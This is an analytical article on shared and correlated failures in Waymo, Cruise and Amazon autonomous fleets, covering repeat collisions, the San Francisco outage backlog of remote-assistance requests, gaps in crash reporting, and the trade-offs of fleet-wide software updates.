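In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other, which is strong evidence of a shared error. The situation was hard for the program both cars ran, so any copy that met it was likely to fail. The number of Waymo cars that passed the pickup safely that day isn't public, so the failure rate for this situation is unknown.

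Aircraft can also repeat an error. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flying one behind the other struck the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Amazon paused deliveries in the area and resumed them within days. It said it had found no fault in the drones or their technology, but it added closer checks of the landscape for moving obstacles such as cranes.

If that is right, the cause may lie less in the flight software than in the obstacle information both drones received, which would also be a shared dependency. A second drone with different software but the same information might have hit the crane too. But the drones are supposed to detect obstacles themselves, so the claim of "no fault" needs some explanation, and it comes from the company whose drones crashed.

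Regulators have found the same pattern over longer periods. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, in a Waymo fleet of about 444 vehicles. In every incident, the Waymo car was the only vehicle driving or may have broken a traffic law. The cars had hit stationary or nearly stationary objects such as gates, barriers and chains. By the time the investigation closed, investigators had collected 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes, and Waymo had issued two software recalls, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

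When one car hits a chain across a car park entrance, every other car running the same software may have the same fault, whereas an investigator can learn little about other human drivers from one driver's crash. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, as it told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered cars based on their software and their ability to drive without a person, whether or not they had encountered a flood.

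### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco, which at one point affected 130,000 customers, put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars across the city stopped mid-trip with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo published an explanation a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they have understood the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its service and was now adapting them to a larger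 fleet.

An outage can quickly overload the employees who answer cars' requests for help. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute, and 20 requests arrive each minute on a normal day. No car then has to wait. If an outage raises the number of requests to 55 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After ten minutes 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask has to wait almost four minutes, probably at a junction. The waiting cars then block other cars, which may need help too.

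The cars stopped because the dark traffic lights made them all need human help at the same moment, and there weren't enough staff to answer them. A test with one car would miss this failure, because the car would ask for help, get an answer within seconds and drive on. To find it, a tester has to simulate the whole fleet together with its support staff, and then remove something the entire city relies on, such as working traffic lights.

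In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. The company said this happened because the crowd at a music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the phone network that the cars used to reach its staff.

Both companies had the logs, and their explanations are plausible. Neither published the data others would need to check those explanations, such as the number of cars waiting at each moment or the length of the delays.

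### Nobody counts collisions within a fleet

No regulator or company appears to publish a count of collisions between cars of the same fleet, and the federal data make such a count hard to produce. Waymo reported over 1,400 crashes between July 2021 and November 2025, but Zhou notes that the data do not separate crashes with human drivers from those with other automated cars. The record of the Phoenix collision lists the other vehicle only as "SUV".

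The incident number doesn't help much either. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explain that it groups one company's reports instead of identifying a crash. They ask NHTSA to change this because several automated vehicles can be in the same crash. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents by hand.

Waymo's download file can partly help identify incidents between two of its cars. Waymo (2025) explains that one case has two rows because two of its cars were involved. But one of them was parked in a valid space at the time, so counting cases with two rows would include incidents in which the two copies were not both driving.

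It would also include crashes in which someone else hits two Waymo cars that happen to be close together:

- In one *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an SUV rolled backwards into a stationary Waymo car and then into another that was waiting behind it.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in January 2026, a car ran a red light and hit another car, and the impact pushed both into two Waymo cars, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*.
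- In Phoenix in November 2026, a speeding SUV crossed a junction and hit two Waymo cars waiting at the lights, as Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi* reports.

These are the most recent crashes involving two Waymo cars, and the cars' behaviour towards each other played no visible part in any of them. Finding crashes where it did means reading the descriptions one by one, and companies black out parts of many of them.

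Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report every minor crash. They must still report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000, if only one vehicle was involved, or if their own car struck something. When two cars from one fleet collide, one has usually struck the other, so these collisions should still appear in the reports. Companies don't have to report standoffs without contact, so the public learns of them only if someone films them.

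Studies that compare robotaxis with human drivers also exclude crashes in many of the places where copies meet. Most of them, including the one by Teoh and colleagues, leave out crashes away from public roads, which were 88 of the 977 incidents in that study. This is reasonable for a comparison with police records, but it would exclude a car park collision like the one in Phoenix, and fleet cars meet each other most often at depots, charging sites and pickup areas.

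### Miles are the wrong denominator

Even a complete list of collisions would not give a rate without a count of the opportunities for collision. Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could include only Waymo in their comparison because other companies publish few or no figures.

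For failures between copies, the useful figure would be the number of meetings, such as how often two cars of a fleet come within 20 metres of each other while both are moving. This grows faster than mileage. If a city has n fleet cars, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the pairs. The figures of 444 and 3,067 vehicles imply that Waymo's fleet grew about sevenfold between May 2024 and January 2026. In a single city, that would mean almost 50 times as many pairs. The real increase was smaller because Waymo also moved into new cities, but meetings must still have grown faster than miles. A quiet record from 2023 therefore says little about 2027.

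The overall crash record sets a rough limit on crashes between copies. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that a reasonable person would report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads. The 1.28 includes crashes between copies, so those can't have been both frequent and serious through 2024, when the study ends. The study doesn't cover blocked streets, which may turn out to be the more common failure.

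### What the companies changed

The published remedies mostly address errors that all the cars share and things that they all need. The table lists the remedies next to the source of each account.

| Incident | Likely type | Main account | Published remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Shared error | Waymo | Software update for the whole fleet |
| Phoenix car park, July 2025 | Meeting of copies | Waymo's report to NHTSA | None; Waymo said it was investigating |
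| Crane in Arizona, October 2025 | Shared error, perhaps also shared information | Amazon | Closer checks for cranes |
| San Francisco dead end, December 2025 | Meeting of copies | Waymo and a neighbour's video | None; Waymo said it would learn from the event |
| Power outage, December 2025 | Shared dependency | Waymo | Update that tells cars about outages |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | Shared error | Waymo's recall report | Interim remedy on every affected car |

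The two incidents in which copies met are the only ones in the table without a specific remedy. Waymo may have fixed the cause without announcing it, since it isn't obliged to explain minor contacts at walking pace. Or the causes may be harder to isolate, because it's possible that neither car did anything wrong on its own.

### One update for every car

Running the same software in every car spreads an error across the fleet, but it also lets the company fix the error everywhere. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that when Waymo's cars do something wrong, engineers can change the software and update the whole fleet at once. Waymo began sending out the fix for towed vehicles nine days after the two collisions and finished about three weeks later. A human driver who hits a badly towed pickup may learn from it, but the other drivers in Phoenix do not.

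The benefit can outweigh the shared error. Suppose a program contains a mistake that causes one incident in every 10,000 car-days, and the company needs 30 days after the first incident to fix it. Compare one fleet of 3,000 cars with ten fleets of 300, each with its own program and its own mistake of this kind.

| | One fleet of 3,000 | Ten fleets of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first incident | 3.3 days | 33 days in each fleet |
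| Further incidents before the fix | 9 | 0.9 in each fleet |
| Total incidents | 10 | 19 |

The single fleet has about half as many incidents because it has only one mistake to discover and discovers it early, while the ten fleets have ten to discover between them. If the ten fleets shared their findings and their mistakes were similar, most of this advantage would disappear.

The comparison changes when a trigger such as a power failure affects every car at once. All 3,000 cars in the single fleet fail on the same afternoon, before anyone can write an update, while ten separate companies might lose only one or two of their fleets. Identical software therefore handles errors well only when they appear one at a time.

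If a software update only partly fixes a fault, every car in the fleet still has the fault. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted at least five more cases in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and Waymo issued a formal recall the following month.

Companies can limit the risk from a software update by sending it to a few cars first. Cars running the old and new versions then share the road, and they may interact badly even if each version works well with copies of itself. Mixing two versions of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, did no extra harm, but TCAS units exchange messages that mean the same thing in both versions. No company has published a similar comparison for robotaxis.

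The bluntest fleet-wide measure is to suspend a type of driving. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and that Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, including in Miami. The cars in Florida ran the same software, so any reason to distrust the California cars on freeways applied to them too.
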